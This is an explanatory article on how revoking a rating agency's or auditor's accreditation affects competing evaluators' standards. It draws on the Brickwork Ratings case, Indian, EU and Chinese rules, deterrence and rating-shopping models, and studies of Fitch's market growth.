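# Revoking One Evaluator's Accreditation: Effects on Rival Evaluators' Standards

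## How evaluators are accredited, paid and sanctioned

A third-party evaluator is a firm that judges a client's product, accounts or debt so that other people can rely on the judgment. Credit-rating agencies grade how likely a borrower is to repay, audit firms check companies' accounts, and testing bodies have begun to examine AI systems. Many of these judgments count for legal or official purposes only while a public authority recognises the firm that made them. That recognition is accreditation, though the law may call it a licence, a registration or an approval. The authority can suspend accreditation for a limited time or revoke it with no fixed end date.

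Revoking one evaluator's accreditation also affects its competitors. In October 2022 the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), the country's market regulator, cancelled the registration of Brickwork Ratings, one of seven domestic rating agencies, over lapses in its rating process. Bloomberg News' *India's Market Regulator Orders Ratings Agency to Shut Down* (2022) reports that Brickwork could take no new business and had six months to close. Seeing a competitor shut down gave the other six agencies a reason to be more careful. But Brickwork's clients now needed a new agency, and they may prefer one that grades leniently. Fear of sanctions might also lead agencies to mark down sound borrowers. Whether the remaining evaluators become stricter, laxer or too harsh should depend on what accreditation is worth to them, who pays them, and how much business the sanction releases.

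### What accreditation is worth

Anyone may publish an opinion about a company's debt, but accreditation gives that opinion legal effect. Under the European Union (2024) regulation on credit-rating agencies, banks, insurers, pension institutions and fund managers may use a rating to comply with Union law only if the agency is registered, with exceptions for foreign ratings accepted through special procedures. The regulation also requires these institutions to assess credit risk themselves and not to rely solely or mechanically on ratings. Even so, where a rule calls for a rating, an unregistered agency cannot sell one that meets the requirement.

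India's banking rules make it possible to express the value of accreditation in money. A bank must fund part of each loan with its shareholders' money, and the size of that part depends on a percentage called the risk weight. The Reserve Bank of India's *Commercial Banks* (2026) contains the central bank's directions on capital for credit risk, which take effect in April 2027. It sets the basic weight for a long-term loan at 20 per cent if the borrower is a company graded AAA or AA and 100 per cent if the company is unrated. If the capital requirement is 9 per cent of the weighted amount, a bank lending ₹100 crore (a crore is ten million) needs ₹1.8 crore of its own capital for a borrower graded AAA or AA and ₹9 crore for an unrated one. The weight rises to 150 per cent if an unrated company owes the banking system a total of more than ₹500 crore. A good grade from an accredited agency therefore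 makes credit cheaper to supply, while the same grade from an unaccredited agency doesn't reduce the capital the bank needs. The profit an agency expects from its accreditation is its licence value, which it would lose if the regulator revoked its accreditation next.

Companies with listed shares are under more pressure to get an audit than a rating, because without a rating they pay more to borrow, but without an audit they can't stay listed. They must publish audited accounts every year, and in the United States the auditor must be registered with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the audit regulator. If an audit firm is banned, all its listed clients therefore have to hire another auditor, as Arthur Andersen's did in 2002.

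### Who pays, and for what

In most of these markets, the party being evaluated chooses and pays the evaluator, which is called the client-pays model. For example, under the People's Bank of China's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Credit Rating Industry* (2019), a rating agency signs an agreement with its client before starting work and reports the result to the client. The agency must let the client object and, with supporting evidence, apply for a new rating.

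Indian bank rules favour the client even more. The Reserve Bank of India generally lets a rating count towards a bank's capital calculation only if the borrower requested and accepted it. A company that dislikes its grade can decline it and approach another agency. This practice, called evaluator shopping, can inflate grades even when everyone is honest. Suppose seven agencies all try to grade a firm correctly, but each errs a little, some upwards and some downwards. If the firm collects all seven grades and keeps the best, the grade that investors see will on average be too high. An agency that keeps losing clients this way then has a commercial reason to inflate its grades.

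The rule for borrowers with several ratings can reward them for seeking a more favourable one. When two agencies have rated a loan, the bank must apply the higher of the two risk weights. When three or more have rated it, the bank applies the higher of the two lowest weights. A borrower with an AA (20 per cent) and an A (50 per cent) therefore gets a weight of 50 per cent. If it buys a third rating and receives another AA, the weight falls to 20 per cent, provided the bank uses all three agencies.

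The Indian directions forbid banks from choosing whichever agency suits them for each loan. They also penalise a borrower that stops cooperating with its agency. Once the agency flags the rating, the loan's risk weight cannot be below 100 per cent, and after six months it rises to 150 per cent until the agency withdraws the rating. The Chinese measures forbid agencies from soliciting business by promising high ratings or low fees, and from tying analysts' pay to the ratings they give. They also require agencies to disclose their largest clients, or at least to file the list with regulators. These rules probably stop agencies from explicitly offering high ratings in exchange for business. They do less about an agency known for leniency, which can attract clients without promising anything.

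When a regulator revokes an evaluator's accreditation, all of that evaluator's clients start looking for a new one at the same time. The remaining evaluators compete for these clients. How many clients are released depends on which sanction the regulator chooses.

### The ladder of sanctions

The mildest sanction is a warning, which leaves the evaluator free to do everything it did before. The warning embarrasses the evaluator and perhaps weakens its position if the regulator takes action again.

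A fine also leaves the evaluator's business intact. For the most serious infringements, the European Union regulation sets a basic fine of €500,000 to €750,000, adjusted for aggravating or mitigating factors. The total may not exceed 20 per cent of the agency's turnover in the previous year, but if the agency profited from the infringement, the fine must at least equal the profit. Under China's measures, fines start at half the income from the rating business concerned and rise to three times that income in serious cases. Because a fined evaluator keeps its clients, its rivals see the penalty but gain no business from it. This makes fines a useful contrast with heavier sanctions, which penalize an evaluator and also free its clients to move to rivals.

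The next sanction is a ban on new clients. The evaluator keeps serving its existing clients, so its rivals gain only the business it would have won during the ban. A regulator can tighten the ban by also barring new assignments from existing clients. European law has two other measures of similar severity. The regulator may forbid a rating agency to issue any ratings until it has corrected the infringement, or it may suspend only the official use of the agency's ratings, in which case the agency can still publish opinions that have no regulatory force.

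The most severe sanction is full cancellation, which leaves the evaluator free to do little more than wind up its affairs. Even then, how quickly clients leave varies a good deal. In the European Union, ratings from a deregistered agency stay usable for at most ten working days if another registered agency has rated the same borrower or security. If none has, the limit is three months, which the regulator can extend by three more in exceptional circumstances. A client with only one rating must therefore find a new agency within that period. In India, SEBI gave Brickwork six months to close, but the Reserve Bank of India, in *Cancellation of the CoR of Brickwork Ratings India Private Limited by SEBI* (2022), told banks to stop obtaining new Brickwork ratings for central-bank purposes immediately. It left the treatment of existing ratings for later.

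Brickwork's penalty was later reduced. In June 2023 the Securities Appellate Tribunal quashed the cancellation on appeal, in *Brickwork Ratings India Private Limited Versus Securities and Exchange Board of India* (2023). SEBI had argued that three inspections had found repeated lapses and that earlier fines had not worked. The tribunal upheld several of the findings but regarded most of them as routine operational errors, found no fraud, and faulted SEBI for not explaining why a lighter measure would be inadequate. An interim order had barred Brickwork from taking new clients during the appeal. In September 2023, according to LatestLY's *Sebi Revokes Wind Up Order Against Brickwork*, SEBI instead barred Brickwork from taking new clients and fresh mandates for six months or until the company had complied with a list of governance changes, whichever was later.

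Brickwork resumed business in March 2024, and its chief executive, quoted in *Brickwork Ratings resumes business operations on SEBI order*, spoke of regaining the market share it had held a few years earlier. In July 2024, the Reserve Bank of India's circular *Basel III Capital Regulations* (2024) still let banks use new Brickwork ratings only for loans of up to ₹250 crore. The Reserve Bank of India's *Basel III Capital Regulations* (2025) lifted that limit in June 2025. Brickwork, which had been due to close within six months, is on the central bank's 2026 list of seven agencies.

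A cancellation can therefore end as a milder penalty, which weakens the threat to other agencies if they expect the courts to step in. In October 2022 the other six agencies could expect to gain all of Brickwork's clients, but a year later they could expect only the new business it was missing. A study that treats the whole period as one event therefore mixes two different incentives.

### Two ways to be wrong

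Judging whether rivals got better or worse requires a measure of quality, and evaluators can make two kinds of error. A missed failure, which studies of ratings call a Type I error, is a favourable judgment followed by failure. A false alarm, or Type II error, is an unfavourable judgment not followed by failure. The table shows invented results for 100 firms.

| Judgment | Firm later failed | Firm did not fail | Total |
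|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 6 (missed failures) | 74 | 80 |
| Unfavourable | 4 | 16 (false alarms) | 20 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Suppose the evaluator, after seeing a rival banned, rates 20 more firms unfavourably, and 3 of those 20 go on to fail. Missed failures drop from 6 to 3, but false alarms rise from 16 to 33. This is an improvement only if lending to a firm that collapses is more than 17/3, or about 5.7, times as bad as turning away a sound one. Investors and borrowers are unlikely to agree on that ratio. An evaluator that rated all 100 firms unfavourably would miss no failures, but its ratings would not help anyone tell sound firms from failing ones.

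Suppose the evaluator does better research and cuts missed failures to 4 while false alarms stay at 16. This is an improvement no matter how heavily each type of error is weighted. Quality has certainly risen only when one type of error falls and the other does not rise. Lower grades, or fewer defaults among favourably graded firms, are not enough to show this, because an evaluator could produce both just by grading more harshly.

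Regulators' tests of rating agencies can miss excessive harshness. Under the Reserve Bank of India directions, banks must check how often firms in each of an agency's grades default within a year. If more than 0.05 per cent of its AAA firms do, the bank must use a risk weight of 30 per cent for that grade instead of 20. There is no adjustment for an agency whose firms default less often than their grades imply, so only clients punish harshness, by leaving. The AAA threshold is also equivalent to one default in 2,000 ratings, so a single default could push a small agency over it.

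### Separating the sanction from everything else

Error counts also change for reasons unrelated to evaluators. In a recession more firms fail, so missed failures rise even if every agency works as it did before. To remove such shared changes, the difference-in-differences method compares the change in an affected group with the change in an unaffected group over the same period.

Say a regulator suspends an agency, and a researcher wants to know whether the agency is stricter once it returns. The agency gave favourable grades to 70 per cent of its clients before the suspension and 58 per cent afterwards. In the comparison group, the share fell from 66 to 62 per cent. The estimated effect is (58 − 70) − (62 − 66) = −8 percentage points. This is correct if, without the suspension, the agency's share and the comparison group's would have changed by the same amount.

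Comparing a suspended agency with its rivals, which rate similar firms in the same economy, misstates the suspension's effect if the rivals also react to it. Suppose the suspended agency's grades fell by 12 points and its rivals' fell by 4, giving an estimated effect of 8 points. If the economy was steady and the rivals' grades fell because the suspension frightened them, the true effect on the suspended agency is the full 12 points. If a recession would have lowered every agency's grades by 10 points, but the rivals softened theirs to win clients, the true effect is 2 points. The grades before and after the suspension are the same in both cases, so they can't be used to tell the cases apart.

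A study of how a sanction affects rival agencies can't use those rivals as its comparison group, and the group it uses instead affects what the result means. It can compare agencies that competed closely with the sanctioned firm with agencies under the same regulator that rarely did. Both groups saw the penalty, so the comparison cancels out any fear they share and mainly measures the effect of the chance to win the sanctioned firm's clients. If the distant agencies cut their favourable grades by 6 points and the close rivals by 2, the close rivals would appear to have become 4 points more lenient, although both groups had become stricter. This caution applies to the studies of China's suspension of the rating agency Dagong, which have reached conflicting results. Using agencies in another country as the comparison group avoids the problem, but they operate in a different economy and rate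 different borrowers.

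## The case that revocation makes rivals stricter

The argument that revocation makes rivals stricter comes from the economics of crime. In 1968 Gary Becker modelled offenders as rational people who compare a crime's expected benefits with its expected costs. According to the summary of his model in *Punishment on the Rating Agencies*, a study of China's rating market, the right combination of punishment and enforcement can deter offenders. An evaluator deciding how lenient to be faces a similar choice, because leniency attracts clients and increases profit but also makes the regulator more likely to revoke the evaluator's accreditation.

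Let g be the extra profit from a year of leniency, V the licence value, and p the amount by which the evaluator thinks leniency raises its chance of losing accreditation that year. The evaluator stays strict if

pV > g.

Suppose g is 2 and V is 100, both in millions of dollars. If an evaluator estimates p at 1 per cent, leniency has an expected cost of 1 and a gain of 2, so it pays. If the regulator then bans a rival and the evaluator raises its estimate to 5 per cent, the expected cost becomes 5 and leniency no longer pays. The break-even estimate is 2 per cent, so a ban changes the behaviour only of evaluators whose estimates rise from below 2 per cent to above it. An evaluator that raises its estimate from 0.1 to 0.5 per cent will stay lenient, even though its estimate has also increased fivefold.

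### Why a ban may frighten rivals more than a fine

Rivals can reasonably raise their estimate of p from 1 to 5 per cent after a single revocation, although that is a large jump. Suppose they don't know how tough their regulator is. They think there is a one-in-five chance that it revokes the accreditation of 5 per cent of lenient evaluators each year, and a four-in-five chance that it never revokes anyone's. Their estimate of p is therefore one fifth of 5 per cent, or 1 per cent. A revocation rules out the second possibility, so their estimate rises to 5 per cent.

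A fine would not have the same effect, because a regulator that never revokes accreditation may still issue fines. Rivals would learn that someone is checking their work, but little about whether they could lose their business. The potential loss is also smaller. A 5 per cent chance of a fine of 10 has an expected cost of 0.5, well below the gain from leniency.

By the same reasoning, rivals should learn less from a second revocation than from the first, since they already know that the regulator is willing to revoke. A successful appeal can also undo some of the effect, as when the tribunal quashed the cancellation of Brickwork's registration. If rivals expect the courts to overturn two out of three revocations, the chance of losing accreditation for good falls from 5 per cent to about 1.7 per cent. Leniency then becomes profitable again, unless an evaluator would lose enough business during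 the appeal to offset the lower risk.

### Where licence value comes from

An evaluator that expects to earn 10 a year indefinitely, and discounts future income at 10 per cent a year, has a licence value of 10 / 0.10 = 100. Economists used future profits to explain honest dealing well before anyone applied the idea to rating agencies. In reputation models such as Klein and Leffler's (1981), a firm has a reason to keep quality high because it wants repeat business from customers who can see that quality. Dittrich (2007), in *The Credit Rating Industry*, treats this mechanism as central to the rating business.

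Reputation can discipline a rating agency even though borrowers pay for the ratings. If investors stop trusting an agency, its high grades no longer help borrowers raise money cheaply, so borrowers have less reason to buy them. But this takes time and depends on investors noticing that the grades are unreliable, whereas revocation imposes the loss of business directly.

Removing a competitor can also raise the licence value of the remaining evaluators. Suppose seven evaluators equally share a total profit of 70 a year. If the regulator bans one and total profit stays the same, each of the other six earns about 11.7 a year, and V rises from 100 to 117. This helps deterrence a little but would not be enough alone. If p stayed at 1 per cent, V would have to exceed 200 before leniency became unprofitable, which in this example would mean cutting the number of evaluators from seven to three. With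 fewer competitors, evaluators might also charge higher fees, which would raise V further.

The higher profits will last only if new firms find it hard to enter, as they did in the United States. White (2009), in *Statement of Lawrence J. White*, told a Senate committee that official recognition of rating agencies had become a barrier to entry and that only three recognised agencies were left by 2000.

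Chu and Rysman used a model in 2019 to estimate that ratings would be less distorted if one of three agencies disappeared. However, *Punishment on the Rating Agencies* points out that they held market shares fixed. Their estimate therefore leaves out competition for the lost agency's clients, which is the main reason to expect rivals to become laxer. Chu and Rysman also warned that the real effect of removing an agency could differ.

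A shrinking market can also help only up to a point. Hörner (2002) argued that competition can strengthen reputation, because losing a good name is a serious threat only if customers have somewhere else to go. A sole remaining evaluator would have a very valuable licence, but its clients could not leave it, and the regulator might not be able to do without it either.

Something like this may have happened in American auditing. Arthur Andersen's collapse in 2002 reduced the largest audit firms from five to four. When prosecutors later pursued KPMG, one of the four, over its tax advice, they settled for a deferred prosecution agreement, under which a firm avoids trial if it meets certain conditions. *Punishment on the Rating Agencies* interprets the agreement as a sign of concern about the effects of another conviction. If the surviving firms conclude that too few of them remain for regulators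 to ban another, p falls while V rises. With V at 150 and p back at 1 per cent, the expected loss from leniency is 1.5, and leniency is profitable. Deterrence should therefore work best when the regulator can remove one evaluator and still have enough left to remove another.

### Rewarding the agency that breaks ranks

The argument so far assumes that each evaluator decides alone. If all of them are lenient, their missed failures rise together, so the regulator can't easily tell whether the evaluators or the economy caused the rise. It also can't revoke every accreditation without closing the market. The evaluators don't need an explicit agreement to end up here, because each one only has to see that its rivals are lenient and that it would lose clients by being strict.

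In 2009 the economist Anno Stolper proposed an approval scheme to deter rating agencies from colluding to inflate ratings. The regulator threatens to deny agencies approval in future periods and rewards an agency that departs from a collusive agreement.

An invented example shows why the reward matters. Three lenient agencies each earn 12 a year. If one becomes strict, it loses clients and its profit drops to 4 for a year. If everything then returns to how it was, the agency has lost 8 and gained nothing, so no agency will want to go first. Now suppose the strict agency's grades expose how inflated the others are, and the regulator refuses to renew the approval of one of them. The two remaining agencies grade accurately and earn 15 a year each. The agency that became strict first now earns 3 a year more than it did when it was lenient. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, that gain is worth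 30, far more than the 8 it lost.

In this example, revenue from the revoked agency's former clients helps to pay for strictness. An ordinary revocation doesn't guarantee this, because those clients can choose the most lenient agency left. To get the result Stolper wanted, a regulator would probably have to influence where the clients go or reward the strict agency in some other way.

The official use of ratings also affects g. *Rating Agencies in the Face of Regulation* (Opp, Opp and Harris, 2010) models agencies that borrowers pay. In the model, agencies generally publish informative ratings, but the ratings can stop being informative altogether when regulation attaches large enough benefits to a high rating. Borrowers then want the grade for its regulatory effect, and agencies sell them inflated ones. India's capital rules, which favour highly graded borrowers, create such a benefit. Accreditation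 therefore gives an agency more to lose, but it can also increase what clients will pay for leniency.

In a model by the economist Matthias Efing, it is better for a regulator to stop using ratings in its rules than to rely on ratings that agencies and banks have corrupted together. But the benefits are largest when the regulator keeps using ratings and disciplines the agencies. This supports the deterrence view, provided the discipline works.

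### Evidence from Chinese companies

Some of the most detailed evidence that punishing one firm changes how others behave comes from companies that are not evaluators. D'Acunto, Weber and Xie (2022), in *Punish One, Teach A Hundred*, studied loan guarantees by companies listed on China's stock exchanges. A listed company often promises to repay a bank loan if a private firm connected to it can't. This helps the private firm borrow, but it can also let a controlling shareholder take money from small shareholders. He might have the listed company guarantee a loan for a wasteful project that benefits only him, and if the borrower defaults, all the shareholders bear the loss.

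The researchers identified 276 punishments for irregular guarantees between 1997 and 2018. In one case, regulators fined a liquor producer 400,000 yuan and its chairman 50,000 yuan because the company had guaranteed loans for its controlling shareholders without the necessary approval. A fine this size is unlikely to send many customers to competitors, so the study is useful for examining the effect of fear separately from the effect of gaining customers.

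D'Acunto and his co-authors studied the first punishment of a state-owned company in each prefecture, an administrative area usually centred on a city. They compared guarantees before and after the punishment, between state-owned and private companies in the same prefecture, and then between that prefecture and others. This last comparison extends the difference-in-differences method by also removing nationwide changes that affected state-owned and private companies differently.

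After the punishment, unpunished state-owned companies in the area cut their guarantees by 1.5 to 3.3 percentage points of assets relative to private ones, depending on the statistical controls. The cut is large, since guarantees by state-owned companies averaged 3.5 per cent of assets over the whole period. Private companies nearby and state-owned companies elsewhere barely reacted.

Several of the other results fit the condition pV > g:

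- The reaction was two to three times as large when the punished company's share price had fallen by more than 10 per cent, relative to what would normally be expected, around the announcement. If a severe penalty makes a bigger impression than a mild one, a ban should have more effect than a fine.
- It disappeared in state-owned companies whose chief executive was within two years of compulsory retirement. Younger executives had more of their careers to lose, which is similar to having a higher V.
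- It was larger where the chief executive had arrived no more than two years before the punishment. New executives could blame their predecessors for the existing guarantees, so cutting them cost less.

The reaction also took time. The estimated cut was 0.8 points over the first year after the punishment, which was too small to distinguish from zero. It averaged 2.4 points over the first three years and 4.0 points over ten years. Companies may have needed time to renegotiate their loans. A study of only the first few months after a revocation could miss a similar change among evaluators.

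State-owned companies reacted about as strongly when the punished company was in their industry as when it was in their area. This is the most relevant finding for rival evaluators because it suggests that direct competitors take notice. The 2022 working paper reports this result, but the abstract of the later journal version, *Punish One, Teach a Hundred*, mentions only companies in the same location.

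It is less clear why the companies reacted. The 2019 version of *Punish One, Teach A Hundred* suggests that a company that sees a peer punished may reassess the probability and consequences of its own punishment, which is close to Becker's account. Later versions put more weight on how vivid the punishment is. D'Acunto and colleagues argue that every listed company had access to the same public announcements, so information alone can't explain why some reacted much more than others. In a 2023 revision, they add that managers may overreact to a punishment that is close to them.

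But some companies can also learn more than others from the same news. When the regulator first punishes a local state-owned company, similar companies learn that their ownership will not protect them, while private companies may never have expected protection. If this is the explanation, the reaction should last as long as the regulator remains willing to punish. An overreaction might fade, although the ten-year average does not suggest that it faded quickly.

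The result is also hard to apply to evaluators because the researchers measured all guarantees, legal and fraudulent. A cut in guarantees, like a fall in an agency's grades, could reflect better judgment or too much caution. Two other findings suggest that at least some of the cut was useful. Productivity rose in the state-owned companies that reacted, and the private firms connected to them borrowed less, so the companies probably hadn't just moved their support to a hidden channel. Still, the study can't show whether an evaluator's fear of punishment would outweigh the chance to win a competitor's clients.

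### What rivals have to know and believe

A revocation makes rivals stricter only if they know what the punished evaluator did wrong, because p is the extra risk of losing accreditation that leniency creates, not the total risk. Suppose that after a revocation, rivals think a lenient evaluator has a 5 per cent chance of being next and a strict one 4 per cent, because the regulator seems unpredictable. Leniency adds only 1 percentage point of risk, so with g at 2 and V at 100 it is still worthwhile, even though rivals are more frightened than before.

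A vague or mixed explanation can have a similar effect. If a rival agreed with the tribunal that Brickwork's lapses were mostly routine errors, it might improve its paperwork without changing any of its grades.

Rivals also have to believe that they could lose their own accreditation. In the Chinese guarantee study, the first punishment of a private company in an area produced no significant cut in guarantees by either state-owned or private companies. *Observed Punishment Spillover Effects* (Dickinson, Dutcher and Rodet, 2015) describes an experiment in which participants chose how much to contribute to a shared fund, and some saw punishment in other groups. Seeing it affected their contributions, but whether they gave more or less depended on their own history of punishment and on whether they were exempt from it. An evaluator that thinks its size or political connections protect it may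 therefore not become stricter after a rival's ban.

Finally, the evaluator has to care about the future. In a 2017 review of research on criminal deterrence, Chalfin and McCrary concluded that even heavy punishment is less likely to deter short-sighted offenders. In the earlier example, an evaluator earning 10 a year had a licence value, V, of 100 because it discounted future income at 10 per cent. If its owners need money now and discount at 50 per cent, V is only 20. A 5 per cent chance of losing the licence then has an expected cost of 1, so leniency is profitable despite the ban.

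The same is true of a small evaluator that earns 2 a year and discounts at 10 per cent, if leniency would bring it the same gain. So large evaluators should be easier to deter than small ones. *Punishment on the Rating Agencies* uses this to explain why the larger Chinese agencies rated more strictly after regulators suspended their competitor Dagong, though studies of the suspension differ on how Dagong's rivals reacted.

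## The case that rivals lower their standards to win the freed clients

A revocation increases the gain from leniency as well as the risk. In an ordinary year most clients stay with their evaluator, so a lenient evaluator wins business slowly. After a revocation, all the banned evaluator's clients must choose a new one within a few months, so the same leniency wins many more of them. The ban therefore raises both g and p in the condition for staying strict, pV > g.

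Suppose a large and a small rival both put p at 5 per cent after the ban. The table gives the amounts in millions of dollars.

| Rival | Licence value (V) | Expected cost of leniency (pV) | Gain from leniency (g) before the ban | Gain from leniency (g) after the ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 100 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Small | 10 | 0.5 | 1 | 3 |

The large rival stays strict because leniency would gain it 4 at an expected cost of 5. For the small rival, leniency is now worth 2.5 after subtracting the expected cost, up from 0.9 when it put p at 1 per cent, even though the risk is five times as high. The regulator could make the small rival strict only by convincing it that leniency adds more than 30 percentage points to its chance of losing accreditation.

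The whole market gets laxer if the small rival must become more lenient to win the freed clients, particularly if it then has to treat its existing clients the same way. If the freed clients move to a rival that is already as lenient as the banned evaluator, standards stay the same and the ban achieves little.

### What the freed clients want

If the regulator banned an evaluator for leniency, many of the freed clients had probably chosen it because it was lenient, and they may now look for another like it.

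Suppose the ban frees 100 clients, 60 of whom would get a lower grade from a strict evaluator. One strict and one lenient rival compete for them. The lenient rival wins those 60 and half of the other 40, for a total of 80. It would have won 50 if it had been strict too, so leniency gains it 30 clients. Among 100 ordinary clients, perhaps only 20 would get a lower grade from a strict evaluator. Leniency would then win 60 clients instead of 50, a gain of only 10.

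Some freed clients will want a strict evaluator. A sound company that has just lost a discredited evaluator may need a strict replacement to reassure its investors. And if the regulator revoked the accreditation for poor record-keeping, the clients may not particularly want a lenient one.

The way rating agencies charge adds to the temptation. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, say agencies typically charge a large fee when they first rate a bond and smaller annual fees afterwards. In 2008 S&P charged companies up to 0.0425 per cent of the value of most deals, or up to $212,500 on a $500 million bond. Much of the reward for winning a client therefore arrives at once. Evidence that the grade was too high may take years to appear, since agencies first rate many corporate bonds ten or even twenty years before repayment is due.

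Competition Policy International's *Looking at Credit Rating Agencies Through a Leegin Lens* quotes a 2007 memo in which Raymond McDaniel, the chief executive of Moody's, described the problem in similar terms. He wrote that "ratings quality has surprisingly few friends", and that issuers, the companies and institutions that sell bonds, want high ratings while investors don't want downgrades. Becker and Milbourn also quote him on how important reputation was to the business. Both remarks can be true of a firm with a valuable licence, but a small agency has less reputation to protect.

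### Honest agencies, dishonest agencies and shopping

In 2009 Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp modelled how issuers shop among rating agencies that truthfully report what they find. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) summarises their result that issuers can gain more by shopping for ratings and selling to naive investors when the agencies' information is noisier. The gain is larger for complicated securities because agencies are more likely to disagree about them.

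Suppose each agency's grade is equally likely to be one notch (one step on the rating scale) too high or too low. An issuer that publishes the better of two grades gets one that is 0.5 notches too high on average. If it can choose from three, the average error rises to 0.75 notches. Removing one of three agencies therefore reduces the inflation from 0.75 to 0.5 notches, but removing one of seven reduces it only from 0.98 to 0.97.

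So evaluator shopping alone does not make a revocation harmful, but it could if the remaining agencies knew the freed clients less well than the banned agency did. If their errors on these clients were two notches instead of one, the better of two grades would be a full notch too high on average, compared with three quarters of a notch for the best of three grades before the revocation.

In the model by Bolton and his co-authors, agencies can also lie. An investment is equally likely to be good or bad, and the agency receives an imperfect signal of which it is. The issuer sees the proposed rating and pays only if it wants the rating published. Some investors take ratings at face value, while others understand the agency's incentives. If an agency calls an investment good against its own signal and the investment then defaults, investors ignore its ratings from then on.

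Suppose the signal is right 80 per cent of the time and bad investments default 25 per cent of the time. An agency that inflates a rating then has a 0.8 × 0.25 = 20 per cent chance of exposure. If its future profits are worth 10, it expects to lose 2 by inflating the rating, so it will do so for any fee above 2. The condition for honest rating is again pV > g, except that here investors rather than a regulator punish the agency.

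An agency can charge more for an inflated rating when more investors are trusting, so Bolton and colleagues expect more rating inflation in booms, when fewer investors check ratings. By the same logic, a well-publicised revocation might make investors more suspicious, which would lower g while the freed clients raise it. How much suspicion lowers g depends partly on regulation, because a fund manager who may buy only highly rated securities has a reason to act on a rating even if he doesn't believe it.

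Their main result is that when agencies report truthfully, a market with one agency works better than a market with two. With the 80 per cent signal, a bad investment has a 20 per cent chance of a good rating from a single agency, but a 36 per cent chance of at least one good rating from two. If the two ratings differ, the issuer can publish the good one and hide the other. Issuers may also set prices that only trusting investors will pay, which drives away better-informed investors. The result holds only if there are enough trusting investors to make this worthwhile, and two truthful agencies are still better than one that inflates its ratings.

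Taken literally, the model suggests that losing an agency does some good as long as the survivor stays honest. But it doesn't describe the competition that follows a revocation. The economists acknowledge in a footnote that when one agency is exposed, the other might earn more afterwards, a gain their model leaves out. An agency has to keep its own accreditation to benefit, which gives it a reason to be honest beforehand. Once the rival has gone, however, the survivors have to compete for its clients, and they can do so by being lenient.

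### What happened when Fitch grew

Regulators seldom remove a rating agency, so economists have mostly studied the effects of a competitor arriving or growing. Becker and Milbourn studied the rise of Fitch, which had long been a minor agency compared with Moody's and S&P. In the median industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten corporate bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007, helped by a merger and two acquisitions. Its growth varied by industry: its average share in real estate rose from 17 per cent in 1995–2000 to 42 per cent in 2001–2006, but in the group that covers air, water and truck transport it rose only from 12 to 15 per cent.

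This unevenness let the researchers compare industries over time, while removing both lasting differences between industries and changes common to all of them. They asked what happened to the ratings of the older agencies where Fitch gained ground:

- Companies' ratings went up. When Fitch's share was 14 percentage points higher, the rise was equivalent to one notch for one company in five. After the researchers controlled for each company's identity and finances, it was one in nine, and the statistical evidence was weaker.
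- Ratings revealed less about bond prices. They explained less of the difference in the interest that investors demanded on different bonds.
- Ratings predicted default less well. In one estimate, companies that S&P graded as speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it graded more safely when Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely when it was high.

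The default result matters most, because a general rise in grades could leave the ranking of companies intact. Becker and Milbourn checked whether Fitch had grown in industries where default was already hard to predict. That explanation seems unlikely, because accounting figures predicted default at least as well in the industries where Fitch grew.

Evaluator shopping doesn't explain the pattern either. Moody's and S&P rated almost every corporate bond sold to the American public, whether or not the issuer paid, so issuers couldn't suppress a rating they disliked. Becker and Milbourn conclude that competition most likely reduced the future profits (V here) that gave the older agencies a reason to protect their reputations. If so, removing an agency should raise V and make the others stricter.

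The argument for laxity requires a different explanation of the same facts, that Moody's and S&P relaxed their standards because their clients now had a realistic alternative. Some evidence supports this. Ratings rose more for companies with heavier debts, which had more to gain from a good rating, and Fitch's own ratings were about 0.2 notches higher than its competitors' ratings of the same bonds. If competition for particular clients loosened standards, a revocation could have a similar effect, since it also leaves many clients open to offers from rivals. The study can't separate this effect from that of the fall in V, because Fitch's growth caused both changes, whereas a revocation would raise both g and V.

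Economists disagree about whether Fitch's growth loosened standards. In *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) controlled for industry characteristics that the data don't record and found no relation between Fitch's share and ratings. Without such controls, ratings and Fitch's share could rise together even if every agency stayed as strict as before. This would happen if, for example, Fitch was expanding in an industry whose prospects were improving in ways that accounts don't capture. The result casts doubt on the rise in ratings, but a null result on the level of ratings doesn't by itself explain why they predicted defaults less well.

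Evidence from other countries tends to support Becker and Milbourn. *Market Power and Credit Rating Standards* (Hung, Kraft and colleagues, 2019) studied S&P's ratings of companies in 27 developed markets from 1994 to 2016. Ratings became stricter after S&P's market share in a region grew. A rise of one standard deviation in that share predicted ratings 0.64 notches lower in the United States and 1.34 notches lower elsewhere.

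Hung and colleagues also examined the United States' 2007 decision to officially recognise the Japan Credit Rating Agency, a local competitor of S&P and Moody's. The two global agencies' ratings of Japanese companies then rose relative to their ratings of companies elsewhere in Asia and the Pacific. Recognition is roughly the opposite of revocation, and the result suggests that a rival's accreditation can affect standards even when the rival is not new to the market. It is less clear how. Hung and colleagues found that the global agencies lost market share in Japan, but HKUST's *Market Power and Credit Ratings Globally and Japan* (2023), a university summary of the research, shows that the local agency's share also fell, from about 70 per cent at the time of recognition to 60 per cent afterwards. If recognition helped the local agency take clients from the global agencies, it must have lost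 more clients elsewhere.

The effect may also depend on which competitor is growing. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* covers ratings of governments between 2000 and 2016. S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share, but lower ones after DBRS, a smaller agency with a relatively lenient policy, did so. Perhaps the larger agencies preferred to distinguish themselves from DBRS rather than copy it. The study also suggests that regulatory pressure weakened the tendency to inflate ratings for market share, as a higher p should.

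### Taking one of three agencies away

Chu and Rysman (2019), in *Competition and Strategic Incentives in the Market for Credit Ratings*, came closer to the case of a revocation by simulating the removal of an agency. They studied commercial mortgage-backed securities, which are bonds repaid from loans on property such as offices and shops. Their model draws on auction theory and treats agencies like bidders, except that an agency improves its bid by being more lenient. The simulated ratings were less distorted with two agencies than with three, which makes sense because a bidder facing fewer competitors usually has less need to bid high.

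They held market shares fixed to keep the two situations comparable, and an invented example shows how this might matter. Three agencies have equal market shares, and each inflates its grades by 0.3 notches on average. After the regulator bans one, the other two inflate grades by only 0.2 notches for their existing clients, but by 0.5 notches for the freed clients, who make up a third of the market. Average inflation is (0.2 + 0.2 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.3 notches, the same as before. If there had been more freed clients, or if the agencies had competed harder for them, the ban would have increased average inflation.

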